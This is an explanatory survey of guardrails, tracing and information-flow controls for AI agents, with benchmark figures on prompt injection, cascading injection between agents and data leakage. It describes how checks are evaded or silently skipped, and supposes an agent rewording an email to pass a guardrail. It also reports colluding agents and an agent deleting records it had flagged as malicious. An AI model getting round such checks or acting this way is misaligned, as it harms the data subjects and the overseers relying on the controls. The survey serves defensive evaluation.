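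All the evidence so far comes from simulations and test systems. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can rerun, a reduced version of AUDITA named the right agent in 40.8 per cent of cases and the right step in 32.1 per cent. Language models given the same logs named the right agent in 41.3 to 51.1 per cent of cases and the right step in 25.5 to 33.7 per cent, so AUDITA's advantage disappeared without reruns.

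### Recovering authorship when the logs are missing

Sometimes an investigator has only the final text, for example because someone copied it into a report and the logs have expired. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes implicit execution tracing, which marks each agent's text as the model writes it.

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a score and choosing among the high-scoring ones. In implicit execution tracing, each agent has a secret key that very slightly raises some scores and lowers others. A reader wouldn't notice the effect, but over many tokens the choices form a statistical pattern. An auditor who holds all the keys measures how well each stretch of text matches each key, finds the points where the best match changes, and assigns each stretch to an agent. Marking the text did not significantly change how well the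 agents solved arithmetic and school mathematics problems.

The paper reports very different success rates for two different measures. The first is the share of tokens that the method assigned to the agent that wrote them, which was 81.8 to 86.7 per cent in groups of four to six agents. Language models that saw only the unmarked text assigned less than 33 per cent correctly, and two older marking methods assigned between 74 and 84 per cent correctly.

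The other experiment used Who&When logs with the agents' names removed. The method first recovered which agent wrote each part, and a language model then named an agent as responsible for the failure. It was right in 21.5 to 24.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 4.2 per cent without the marks. These figures are low because both steps introduce errors. With the original names, the same model was right in 35.2 to 54.3 per cent.

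The comparison with 0 to 4.2 per cent also makes the method look more useful than it is. A log that calls every participant "Agent" gives the language model no names to choose from, so the model could hardly have done better. The experiment mainly used the shorter logs from automatically assembled systems. Zhang and colleagues calculate that choosing an agent at random is right 29.1 per cent of the time for these logs, so an auditor with a list of the agents might have done slightly better than the method by guessing.

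The method also works only if every agent marks its text from the start, which requires control over how the model chooses tokens. Nian, Cao and colleagues don't consider attackers who remove or forge the marks. Ordinary editing also weakens the marks. Translating the text into Chinese and back reduced the share of correctly assigned tokens by more than five percentage points.

Even perfectly recovered text wouldn't show what the agents did. *TRACE* (2026) explains that converting an agent's decisions into structured records, such as tool calls and their arguments, largely removes the marked tokens. The words of the email could show that the notification agent wrote it, but not which query ran, whether a guardrail blocked an earlier draft or whether a manager approved the final one. The text therefore couldn't be used to check whether the agents followed a rule that requires a manager's approval.

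Recovered authorship could also point to the wrong agent. If the notification agent typed out the personnel rows itself, they would carry that agent's mark. If software copied them directly from the database into the attachment, they would carry no mark, because no language model wrote them. Either way, the email would contain no trace of the database agent, even if its query had caused the disclosure.

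## What do input and output guardrails check?

A guardrail runs before an agent takes an action such as sending an email, while tracing links a failure to an agent only afterwards. The guardrail's result depends on what the harness passes to it, which may be a user's message, a model's reply, a retrieved document or a tool call with its arguments.

### Classifiers that read text

Llama Guard, Meta's 2023 model for screening chatbot messages, sorts text into safe and unsafe. Mozilla.ai's guide *Llama Guard* describes how a check works:

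1. The software puts the user's message into a template that lists 14 categories of hazard, from violent crimes to abuse of code interpreters. It can add the assistant's reply.
2. The model writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories that the text violates.
3. The software around the model reads this verdict and decides whether to block the text.

Developers can also turn the verdict into a score. According to Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, they can use the probability of the first token in the model's answer as the probability that the text is unsafe, then pick a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text.

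Meta later released Llama Guard 3, which works in eight languages and is tuned for calls to search tools and code interpreters. Llama Guard 4 also accepts images, according to NVIDIA's model catalogue.

The classifier outputs only a verdict and category codes, which the harness must save for anyone to see them later. In the email case, an investigator might learn from a code that the first draft raised a privacy concern, but not which lines raised it. The classifier also has no information about which recipients are allowed to see which records, unless someone adds it.

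### One command as text and as an action

On Unix-type computers, the command `rm -rf /` is an instruction to delete every file it can reach. A chatbot's explanation of the command is harmless and useful to a student who asks what it does, but an agent that sends the same characters to a command-line tool may delete the files, even if the surrounding conversation was innocent.

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) argues that Llama Guard's verdict on this command depends on the surrounding text, not on the deletion being irreversible. A check on the action would start with the tool, its arguments and what the tool can reach. It might allow the command on a disposable test machine.

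Yang's own system classifies each proposed action by type, compares it with 170 rules and looks for dangerous sequences in the session so far. It then returns a verdict of allow, warn, block or review. A review verdict sends the action to a person or a second policy, and is also the default if part of the system fails. The system also reports which rules matched, the risks it found and any alerts about sequences, which tells an investigator much more than a category code would. It gave the expected verdict in 95 per cent of Yang's 300 test scenarios. It scored 96.7 per cent on another 630, but only after Yang had patched the rules, so the higher figure doesn't show how it would perform on unfamiliar actions.

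*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used logs from three existing test sets to measure how often guard models recognise an unsafe tool call before it runs. AgentHarm contains harmful requests from users, while ASB and AgentDojo also contain ordinary tasks into which an attacker has planted instructions. The table gives the percentage of unsafe calls that each model detected, counting controversial calls as unsafe.

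| Model | AgentHarm | ASB | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 81 | 15 | 22 |
| Qwen3Guard, another text classifier | 85 | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-4o, a general model | 96 | 60 | 100 |
| TS-Guard, trained on tool calls | 97 | 94 | 89 |

The text classifiers did well when the user's request was itself harmful and badly when the conversation looked ordinary. GPT-4o's perfect score on AgentDojo is misleading, because its overall accuracy was only 56 per cent and the published counts imply that it also flagged about 62 per cent of the safe calls. TS-Guard, Mou and colleagues' own model, had other parts of ASB in its training data, which probably helped it on that test set. Its result on AgentDojo is therefore better evidence that training on actions helps.

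### A programmable sequence of checks

NeMo Guardrails, an open-source library from NVIDIA that also dates from 2023, lets developers place several checks around a model. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* groups these checks, called rails, by stage:

- Input rails check the user's message before the model receives it.
- Retrieval rails filter the documents that the software has found for the model.
- Dialog rails keep a conversation within a planned course.
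- Execution rails check tool calls and their results.
- Output rails check the model's reply before it reaches the user.

A guardrail can use text patterns, a classifier, an outside service or the developer's own code. It can block a message or, for personal data, mask the sensitive parts and let the rest through. According to NVIDIA, developers can run the checks inside their application, call them from a coding agent just before it uses a tool, or place them in a gateway that requests to the model pass through.

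The library now also has tool checks that don't need a language model. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* describes the sequence:

1. The application sends the model the conversation and a list of tools.
2. The model writes a tool call. The library checks that the tool is on the list and that the arguments have the declared format.
3. The application runs the tool and sends back the result.
4. The library checks that the result answers an earlier call, names the same tool and is well formed.
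5. The model receives the result.

These checks block the request if they find a violation or if an error prevents a decision. But they would block nothing in the email case. The database agent's query would name an allowed tool, and its 412 personnel rows would be a valid result because the library doesn't examine the result's content. The email call would contain an address, text and an attachment in the correct format.

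If the model's response contains only a tool call, the library skips the output rails that read text, so an output rail for personal data would miss the rows in the attachment. The company would need its own rule for the email tool.

The new tool checks are part of an experimental engine that developers have to turn on. If a developer misspells the name of a check, the library can fall back to its older engine and run none of the new checks. The library only logs a warning when this happens, unless the developer has chosen a setting that raises an error instead.

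The library can record its decisions in OpenTelemetry's format. NVIDIA's *Span Reference* lists one span for each rail, with its name, its type and a field that shows whether it stopped the request. In the experimental engine, the reason for a block appears only if the developer has turned on content recording, which is off by default, as in OpenTelemetry's own conventions. NVIDIA's *Tracing Guardrails* cites the same privacy concerns. With default settings, the trace of the email case could show which rail blocked the first draft, but not the draft's contents or the reason for the block.

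When an application runs the checks separately from the model, the application decides whether to continue, so a recorded "block" doesn't prove that the email wasn't sent. A recorded pass can also be unreliable. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* explain that the library's checking service used to return a pass when the requested checks couldn't run on a message, and now returns an error, so an investigator reading an old log would need to know which version produced it.

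### Combined detectors, hooks and cloud filters

LlamaFirewall, which Meta released in 2025, combines several detectors for agents. One looks for prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules. Another compares the agent's reasoning with the user's goal, and a third looks for security faults in code the agent writes.

The goal check could help in the email case if a planted instruction had made the agent add personnel rows, because the agent's reasoning might no longer fit a request for departmental totals. The check might miss the error if the agent had misunderstood the request, since its reasoning could still appear to fit the goal.

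LlamaFirewall stops the agent's whole task when it detects a problem. Mou and colleagues criticise this because a planted instruction often sits inside a legitimate task that the agent could still finish. They instead return the guardrail's explanation to the agent, which then plans a different action. They report that this reduced harmful tool calls by 65 per cent on average and raised completion of legitimate tasks under attack by about 10 per cent. They describe LlamaFirewall detecting a problem and stopping the task, but do not mention it keeping a lasting record of the decision.

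Feedback can also correct ordinary mistakes. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested checks for wrong arguments, skipped tools and unnecessary calls in 580 scenarios. An agent that fails a check can revise its plan and retry. If it runs out of retries, the guardrail blocks the call and sends a person the full history of the interaction, including earlier feedback. The checks recovered 19.9 per cent of failures, with a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent. The researchers, most of whom work for the agent company Vectara, present these checks only as a proof of concept.

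Feedback is also risky because an agent may use it only to find wording that gets past the check, as the notification agent may have done. If the harness had sent the approver both drafts and the reason the first was blocked, the approver would at least have had cause to open the attachment.

Developers can attach guardrail checks to hooks, which are points where an agent development kit runs the developer's code before continuing. Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes two hooks in its Strands Agents kit. One runs before the model receives a message, a retrieved document or data from another agent. The other runs after the model chooses a tool but before the tool is called, so it can inspect the arguments and cancel the call. Developers write the hook code, so they also decide what it records.

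A hook can pass a tool call's arguments to a cloud provider's filter. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) classes Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Llama Guard and LlamaFirewall as text-level controls that can't govern how an agent uses its tools. This is a little too broad, since a hook can apply a text filter to an email before the agent sends it. But the filter would check only the email's text, not whether this employee may send these rows of data to this recipient. Other cloud services place the check closer to the tool call. Microsoft Foundry, for example, applies guardrails when its agents call a tool and again when the tool responds.

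### Rules for tool calls

Determined attackers still get past many filters. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) concludes from earlier attacks that defences that depend on a text's surface form are fragile. Rule-based gates avoid part of this problem by checking facts about a tool call, such as its recipient.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for such rules. Each rule has a triggering event, conditions to check, and a response if all the conditions hold. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run another action the developer has chosen, or ask the model to reconsider.

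AgentSpec applies the rules before an action, after the action's result arrives and when the agent finishes. In the email case, the company could write a rule that requires a person to inspect any email going outside the company with an attachment of more than 20 rows. The rule would apply to both drafts because rewording the covering text doesn't shorten the attachment. But Nian and colleagues found that AgentSpec saves no lasting audit record, so the company would have to store the decision itself.

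Wang and colleagues wrote rules for 25 kinds of risky code and tested them on an agent that had received risky instructions. The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run. Most of the others came from two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the fault. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 harmless and let them run. In a test with household robots, the rules prevented every hazardous action, but the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. These results are favourable partly because the rules came from descriptions of the same risks as those in the tests.

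Rules detect only the problems that someone has described in advance. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) tested AgentSpec with three default rules, which covered destructive deletion, sending data out and access to system files. The failures in its tests were different, such as an agent drifting from its role or rewriting its goal. Similarly, a rule that checks only email attachments would miss private details in the body of an email.

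### Turning a written policy into rules

Someone also has to write the rules. NOMOS, which Yu and colleagues published in October, turns a company's written policy into rules for tool calls:

1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes a rule for each clause, and repeats this five times.
3. A program repairs or rejects rules that can't work, and keeps those that appear in most of the repetitions.
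4. While the agent works, another program checks each tool call against the remaining rules.

The third step matters because language models write many defective rules. One clause required the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else. The resulting rule blocked every tool, including the tools that identify customers, until identification was complete, so no conversation could have continued. Yu and colleagues found structural faults in 29 of 79 proposed rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a retailer.

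The gate relies only on tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent's claim that a manager has approved an email doesn't count as approval. Each approval covers one attempt, so a retry needs a new one. When the gate blocks a call, it returns an error to the agent with the rule and the clause behind it. This error would be useful evidence, but a company that leaves tool results out of its traces might not keep it.

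When a gate lacks the facts needed to check a rule, it may block or allow an email, depending on the rule. If the rule requires approval before an email is sent and the gate has no record of approval, it blocks the email. If the rule forbids emails that contain personnel rows and the gate has no record of what the attachment contains, it lets the email through. An auditor missing the same facts couldn't determine whether the policy was followed.

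In simulated customer service, the share of state-changing calls that violated policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent for the retailer. The airline agent also made fewer state-changing calls, 116 instead of 353, but completed its tasks more consistently.

The loss of legitimate work can be much greater elsewhere. In a set of tasks in the messaging service Slack, one repair to the rules reduced the number of attacks that led to a completed call from 15 in 105 trials to none, but it also cut the completion rate for legitimate tasks from 57.1 to 14.3 per cent. Even a correct gate enforces only the rules in the policy. In banking tests, the gate refused every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 trials the agent sent an attacker's payment to someone the customer had paid before, which the policy allowed.

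Companies can also derive rules from traces. Abaev and colleagues record an agent's normal work during a trial period, then restrict the agent to similar tool arguments and to sequences of tool calls that appeared in the recordings. This saves people from listing every permitted value. But it assumes that nobody misused the agent during the trial, and a legitimate task that didn't come up then may look like a violation later.

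### Does it help to check the action?

*RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, July 2026) compared text checks and action checks on the same agents. The study tested each of four models on 400 scenarios involving money, health records, email, files and system administration. Each model repeated its scenarios under four conditions, giving 1,600 runs per condition. The table gives the percentage of runs in which an agent carried out an unsafe tool call.

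| Condition | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 8.0 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 10.6 |
| Check on the model's text only | 7.2 | 14.0 | 2.4 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| Check on the tool call before it runs | 5.2 | 13.2 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Check on the tool call, then a chance to revise the plan | 4.4 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 7.1 |

The last condition reduced unsafe calls by 33 per cent compared with no guardrail (p = 0.007). The paper's abstract attributes this reduction to checking tool calls, but the figure also includes the effect of letting agents revise their plans. Checking tool calls alone reduced unsafe calls by 27 per cent (p = 0.027). The reduction from text checks was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.060).

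The difference between action checks and text checks was well within chance (p = 0.744), so the experiment doesn't establish that action checks are better overall. Much of the text checks' success came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended not to make a tool call when it had refused in its text. For the other three models, the average was 10.0 per cent with text checks and 8.0 per cent with action checks. A company would therefore have to test a guardrail with the model it uses, and test it again when it changes models.

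The benefit also varied by task. With action checks and revised plans, unsafe access to health records fell to zero, but the rate of unsafe actions in system administration fell only from 21.5 to 16.5 per cent. Agents revised their plans after a block 31 times and never switched to a different unsafe call. This is encouraging for the use of feedback, but 31 revisions are too few to rule out the kind of rewrite seen in the email case.

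The reported percentages correspond to whole numbers of runs if each model faced 250 scenarios, but not if it faced 400 (2.4 per cent of 400 is 9.6 runs), so the rates may cover only the scenarios that annotators had labelled unsafe. The paper also puts task completion at about 70 to 71 per cent in the text but 34 to 38 per cent in a chart, although both sets of figures changed little between conditions. Verma and colleagues were testing their own product, and they acknowledge that it still needs a comparison with human judgement.

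### What a guardrail can see from its position

These results cover only calls that reached the guardrail. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) examined how much of an agent's activity different guardrails and other runtime controls can check. They identified 15 ways an agent's action can take effect and eight arrangements of controls, including one with no control. A control can check only what passes through the point where it is placed, and no single position covers everything.

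Checks placed where they cover the most actions have the least information about what those actions mean. A check inside the harness can read the tool's name, its arguments and the conversation. A check deep in the operating system covers far more activity, including that of programs unrelated to the agent, but only as basic operations on files and connections, without a tool name or conversation. Toyoda and colleagues therefore recommend combining controls at different layers. They found that most existing products are in positions with narrower coverage.

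One method checks a control's own log against an independent record from the operating system. This would help an auditor, because a guardrail can't log an action that never reached it. A company that reports no blocked emails in a month should also be able to say which outgoing messages passed through its guardrail.

In this work, "checked" means only that an action passed a control, not that the control judged it correctly or that the company's policy was sensible. The runs tested only four of the 15 ways to act, using scripted actions instead of a live model. The conclusions about the other 11 come from analysing the designs.

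### Does blocking matter more than auditing?

Some engineers would spend a limited budget on better guardrails before better record-keeping, because blocking an action prevents harm that an audit could only explain afterwards. They have a strong case for actions that nobody can undo, such as emailing personnel records to an outsider. A company that could afford only one control on its email tool should probably choose a guardrail that blocks such messages.

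Nian and colleagues are right that blocks, permissions and overrides all need a record, because someone may later have to judge whether they were mistakes. In one of Yu and colleagues' trials, a policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the language model turned this into a rule that forbade requests when a bill was overdue. When the researchers replayed the rule over recorded runs, they found that it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in runs that had ended successfully. Without those recordings, a high number of blocks might have looked like evidence that the rule worked.

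The tool calls a guardrail permits need to be recorded because some of them will be unsafe. Even in RAIL Guard's best condition, agents carried out about two-thirds as many unsafe tool calls as they did with no guardrail. To fix such a failure, an engineer needs to know whether the guardrail never received the call, received it and wrongly allowed it, or failed to run.

Wang and colleagues overrode the flags on 58 programs and let them run after examining the code and judging it harmless. A log that stores only the outcome would record the same "allow" if an approver had clicked through the warning without reading it.

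Most of the products and research systems described here leave the developer to keep at least part of this record, although Aegis, a research system, signs its decision records. For the second email, the company would need to have saved the text the guardrail examined, the rule and software version it applied, its verdict, and what the approver saw before agreeing.

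## Do guardrails protect agents from one another?

Most guardrails check what passes between an agent and its users, documents or tools. In a multi-agent system, agents also send text to each other, and a harmful message can come from an agent that the receiver has good reason to trust. One of the two most effective defences so far compares each message with a written description of the agents' roles. The other keeps untrusted text away from the agent that chooses what to do next, so neither relies only on looking for suspicious text.

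### Why messages between agents are hard to filter

A message from one agent to another carries both data and instructions. In the email case, the orchestrator gives the notification agent some figures and tells it to send them to a named recipient, and the notification agent is supposed to comply. An agent shouldn't take orders from a web page, so a filter can treat commands in one as suspicious. If applied to messages between agents, the same filter would block the instructions they need for ordinary work.

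*ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how attackers can exploit this trust. In an agent cascading injection, one compromised agent passes malicious instructions to the others. These messages often lack the patterns typical of earlier prompt injections and can look the same as harmless ones. In one benchmark case, a compromised agent puts a real person's name in a copyright comment at the top of some code and urges later agents to keep it. The code works, so a check would catch the attack only if it identified the name as private and irrelevant to the task.

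Each agent also receives only part of the information about the task. The database agent's input may not specify who will receive its results, and the notification agent's input may not include the fact that the employee asked only for totals. If one of them is an opaque agent supplied by another company, a guardrail can check the request and the reply but not the tool calls in between.

### What the attack benchmarks test

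ACIArena contains 1,356 test cases, which pair tasks in mathematics, coding, science and medicine with 28 attacks. The attacker plants text in an agent's inputs, changes the agent's standing instructions or alters a message on its way to another agent. The attacker tries to divert the system, ruin its work or extract secrets.

With GPT-4o-mini, attempts to divert coding tasks succeeded every time against two of the six systems. CAMEL resisted best, but it solved only 14 per cent of the coding tasks when nobody attacked it, so it may often have been too ineffective to carry out the attacker's instructions.

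Existing defences had mixed results. One system, AutoGen, was slightly more vulnerable to diversion with a text classifier than without one (96.4 per cent against 92.8). Repeating the user's task after untrusted text cut diversions of another system, MetaGPT, from 79.4 to 10 per cent, but raised the theft of secrets from 60.4 to 71.6 per cent. An and colleagues suggest that these thefts were disguised as part of the task, so repeating the task reinforced them. The attacks were chosen partly because they resembled ordinary prompts, which made them harder to detect, but a competent attacker would choose them the same way.

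*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tests teams of four agents against 300 attacks in five fields, including finance and health care. In some attacks, the hostile agents are part of the team. A "Byzantine" agent gives wrong or meaningless answers, colluding agents pursue the attacker's goal together, and contradicting agents derail the task by disagreeing. Other attacks come through the user's request or a tool's output.

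With GPT-4o and a central orchestrator, requests that falsely claimed to come from someone in authority succeeded 78 per cent of the time, attacks by Byzantine agents 38 per cent and attacks by colluding agents 2 per cent. The figure for collusion is low partly because often only one of the two colluding agents did its part. In one run, an agent flagged a request to delete all quiz records as possibly malicious and then deleted them.

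*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how much private information agents share needlessly. A typical scenario gives the agents 29 private fields, but the task requires only three. Any other field in a message counts as a leak, even if no outsider reads it. In the email case, the leak would therefore occur when the database agent handed over the personnel rows, before anyone drafted an email.

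Across 4,979 runs with five older models, private data appeared in 27.2 per cent of final outputs and 68.8 per cent of exchanges between agents. In 41.7 per cent of runs, the agents leaked data internally but the final output was clean. A check on outputs would therefore miss about 60 per cent of the runs with any leak. The paper gives 41.7 per cent as the share of violations such a check would miss, but that figure is a share of all runs.

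Attacks made little difference to how often messages between agents leaked data, which happened in 69.3 per cent of runs without an attack, 70.6 per cent with a weak attack and 66.3 per cent with a strong one. Most of the leakage was therefore ordinary oversharing, which a detector of planted instructions would not be expected to flag. In a separate test, a filter on final outputs reduced leaks in those outputs from 48 to 1 per cent but left internal leaks at 31 per cent. When El Yagoubi and colleagues applied similar redaction to messages and shared memory in 120 scenarios, internal leaks fell from 31.5 to 2.4 per cent. Task completion also fell, from 78.6 to 73.9 per cent, mostly where agents legitimately needed to share data.

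### How MAS-Guard works

MAS-Guard, which Kachuee and colleagues at Oracle published in October 2026, combines checks inside agents with checks on the messages between them. Inside an agent whose harness allows it, a language model separate from the agent's own performs three checks:

- **User messages:** whether the text tries to override the agent's instructions.
- **Tool results:** whether returned content contains planted instructions.
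- **Tool calls:** whether an action that could change something fits the user's request.

The tool-call check covers the kind of action, not its details. In the email case, it could confirm that the employee had asked for an email, but it isn't meant to verify that the recipient or attachment was right.

Those judgements fall to the agent charters. A charter states an agent's purpose, the message formats it may send and receive, the content it must not pass on, the topics it may or may not deal with, and capabilities such as internet access. The control plane is the central configuration that links each running agent to its charter and lists the permitted routes between agents. When the database agent sends a message to the notification agent, the system proceeds as follows:

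1. It looks up both charters. The company can have it isolate messages from agents without one.
2. It checks the route. A ban overrides a permission, and a separate setting covers routes that nobody has listed. A permitted route doesn't exempt the message from the later checks.
3. It compares the message with the sender's rules for output and the receiver's rules for input. Code checks formats and capabilities, scanners or classifiers look for prohibited content, and a language model judges the topic.
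4. It turns each violation into a decision to reflect (send the agent feedback), confirm (ask a person) or block, and applies the strictest. If it finds no violation, it allows the message.

The database agent's charter could prohibit it from sending personnel details. The system might then block the personnel rows before they reached the notification agent. This would work on the agent's first mistake, unlike a defence based on its reputation.

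However, blocking a message mid-task can have side effects. In one harmless test, a rival guardrail, AgentDoG-1.5, blocked the query results that an orchestrator was forwarding to a notification agent. The notification agent sent the email anyway, with a note that the data was unavailable.

### The results behind the average

Kachuee and colleagues tested MAS-Guard and eight other defences on six benchmarks, with three models running the agents. When GPT-5.6-Terra ran the agents, 27.1 per cent of attacks succeeded without a guardrail. LlamaFirewall, which combines several detectors, lowered that to 22.1 per cent, and MAS-Guard lowered it to 4.8 per cent.

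More than half of the 6,615 attacks came from two single-agent benchmarks, ASB and OverThink. ASB tries to make an agent run a malicious tool. OverThink hides an irrelevant puzzle in a retrieved document to make the model waste computing power, which is a very different harm from disclosing personnel records. The other four benchmarks are ACIArena, AgentLeak, TAMAS and OmniLeak. Kachuee and colleagues rebuilt OmniLeak from a published description because its code and data were unavailable.

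The table gives attack success rates in per cent for GPT-5.6-Terra. The combined rows weight each benchmark's rate by its number of attacks.

| Benchmark | Attacks | No guardrail | LlamaFirewall | MAS-Guard | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACIArena | 1,000 | 24.0 | 22.7 | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| AgentLeak | 666 | 23.1 | 21.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| OmniLeak | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TAMAS | 355 | 7.6 | 5.1 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
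| **All multi-agent** | **3,021** | **14.0** | **12.9** | **5.0** | **1.4** |
| ASB | 1,270 | 44.6 | 19.6 | 13.2 | 39.3 |
| OverThink | 2,324 | 34.5 | 35.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **All single-agent** | **3,594** | **38.1** | **29.8** | **4.7** | **13.9** |
| **All six** | **6,615** | **27.1** | **22.1** | **4.8** | **8.2** |

MAS-Guard reduced successful attacks by about 64 per cent on the multi-agent benchmarks, compared with 82 per cent overall. LlamaFirewall made little difference on the multi-agent benchmarks. FIDES, a defence from Microsoft, reduced successful attacks there more than MAS-Guard did, while the other six defences left between 10.6 and 13.6 per cent of attacks successful. FIDES also had the lowest multi-agent attack success rate with the other two models. With Muse-Glimmer-30B, the rate was 3.2 per cent for FIDES and 4.1 per cent for MAS-Guard. With Grok-4.3, it was 4.0 per cent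 for FIDES and 13.6 per cent for MAS-Guard.

The multi-agent averages are low partly because a third of the attacks come from OmniLeak, and GPT-5.6-Terra resisted nearly all of those without a guardrail. Grok-4.3 was more vulnerable, scoring 16.3 per cent on OmniLeak and 38 per cent across the four multi-agent benchmarks without a guardrail.

Kachuee and colleagues also turned parts of MAS-Guard off to find out which checks mattered. The next table shows the percentage of attacks that still succeeded with GPT-5.6-Terra.

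| Checks in use | Multi-agent | Single-agent | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | 38.1 | 27.1 |
| Fixed rules on routes, formats and capabilities | 13.3 | 37.4 | 26.4 |
| Checks of messages' meaning against the charters | 5.5 | 35.3 | 21.7 |
| Checks inside agents | 10.8 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| All | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.8 |

Overall, the checks inside agents appear to provide nearly all the protection. Between agents, the charter checks on meaning alone are almost as effective as the whole system. Fixed rules provide little protection because most attacks use permitted routes, valid formats and available tools. They are still useful for absolute requirements, such as a ban on web addresses in a particular agent's messages, because code enforces them the same way every time.

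### Why FIDES does worse overall

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, designed FIDES to work without recognising an attack. It labels data by whether its source is trusted and by who may read it. It then controls what reaches the planner, the part of an agent that chooses the next action:

1. A tool returns labelled data, such as the text of an email from outside the company.
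2. If the data is less trusted or more confidential than what the planner has read so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
3. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also have a separate language model, which has no tools, answer a question about the contents. FIDES can restrict the answer to "yes" or "no", which leaves almost no room for a planted instruction.
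4. Before a tool call runs, a program checks the labels against the company's policy.

When an agent combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both may read the result. If R(x) is the set of people who may read x, then:

R(x and y) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

If personnel and payroll staff may read the individual rows, and personnel and finance staff may read the departmental totals, then only personnel staff may read a summary that draws on both. FIDES can refuse to send an email unless every recipient is allowed to read its contents. In the email case, this would have stopped the attachment from reaching an outsider if someone had labelled the personnel records correctly.

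In the comparison, FIDES also hid untrusted messages from other agents, which probably explains its results on ACIArena and AgentLeak. Its poor overall score comes from ASB, where 39.3 per cent of attacks succeeded. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages, the agent's standing instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, so FIDES was not designed to stop attacks placed in them. Some ASB attacks are in the user's message, and many TAMAS attacks are in the user's message or the agents' standing instructions.

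The set-up may also have weakened FIDES. Kachuee and colleagues describe its hidden variables and separate model, but not the policy check in the last step. Costa and colleagues report that, with suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in the AgentDojo benchmark. Without policy checks, every planner they tested, including FIDES, allowed practical attacks.

Hiding data also makes agents less useful. Across the harmless tasks, the average usefulness score with GPT-5.6-Terra was 50 per cent without a guardrail, 48.4 with MAS-Guard and 43.3 with FIDES. Most of FIDES's loss came from OverThink, where the share of correct answers fell from 81.3 to 49.1 per cent. OverThink's questions depend on retrieved documents, which FIDES keeps from the planner. On the four multi-agent benchmarks combined, FIDES scored 40.4 per cent and MAS-Guard 41. FIDES can also reduce usefulness outside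 question answering. With Grok-4.3, it lowered completion of OmniLeak's harmless tasks from 87.4 to 67.5 per cent.

A company whose agents mainly move data between known systems might therefore prefer FIDES, while one whose agents must read and interpret outside documents might lose too much functionality. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available to developers as part of the company's Agent Framework. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes prototypes based on the same approach for its coding assistant and for MCP. One prototype is meant to prevent an attack in which a stranger posts a request in a public code repository and the assistant replies with information from a private repository.

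### How far to trust the comparison

Kachuee and colleagues configured the rival defences themselves, and at least one was far less effective than its inventors had found. An and colleagues reported that their defence, ACI-Sentinel, reduced diversions of MetaGPT's coding tasks from 79.4 per cent to zero. In the new comparison, it lowered the ACIArena rate only from 24 to 22.5 per cent. The newer model and wider mix of attacks may explain part of the gap, but the two versions of the defence also work differently. The original trims what an agent retains after every step, while the new version filters the agent's outgoing answer.

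MAS-Guard also benefited from detailed policies. A language model drafted its charters from each benchmark's documentation and from examples not in the final test. For AgentLeak, a program filled in the permitted and forbidden fields for every scenario. Few companies would have such an exact list for every task, so MAS-Guard might allow more leaks in ordinary use. Even with the list, it blocked a harmless request that contained only permitted fields.

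The experiment had no human approvers. When a check called for confirmation, the system withheld the action, so "confirm" worked much like "block". A real approver might let some attacks through.

MAS-Guard assumes the company can trust the orchestration layer, the software that carries messages between agents. An attacker who controlled that software, or sent messages around it, would escape the checks.

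Opaque agents are a more common problem. A check on a supplier's reply can't detect a tool call that the supplier's agent hid, or undo an email it has already sent. With the checks inside agents turned off, MAS-Guard still held the success rate of multi-agent attacks to 5.1 per cent, which suggests that checks at the boundaries can provide much of the protection. But those checks covered many tool calls, and a truly opaque agent would have hidden its tool calls from them.

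### What evidence these systems keep

Each MAS-Guard check returns a verdict and a reason. The system keeps the results of all the checks inside an agent, including those overridden by a stricter decision. An investigator could therefore learn that one check blocked the first email because of its contents while another only asked for confirmation. Many guardrails keep less than this. The investigator could also compare the event with a written rule in the charter. The company would have to save the version of the charter in force that day, since a later edit could make a permitted message look like a violation.

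Two settings could mislead someone who reads only the decisions. In "shadow mode", MAS-Guard records what it would have done but lets every message through, so a logged "block" might refer to an email that went out. If the checks exceed an optional time limit (45 seconds in the experiments), the system cancels them, records the timeout and lets the message pass. The log must therefore show the mode and any timeout next to each decision. Kachuee and colleagues describe no signatures or retention period for these records, so their integrity as evidence would depend on where the company stored them.

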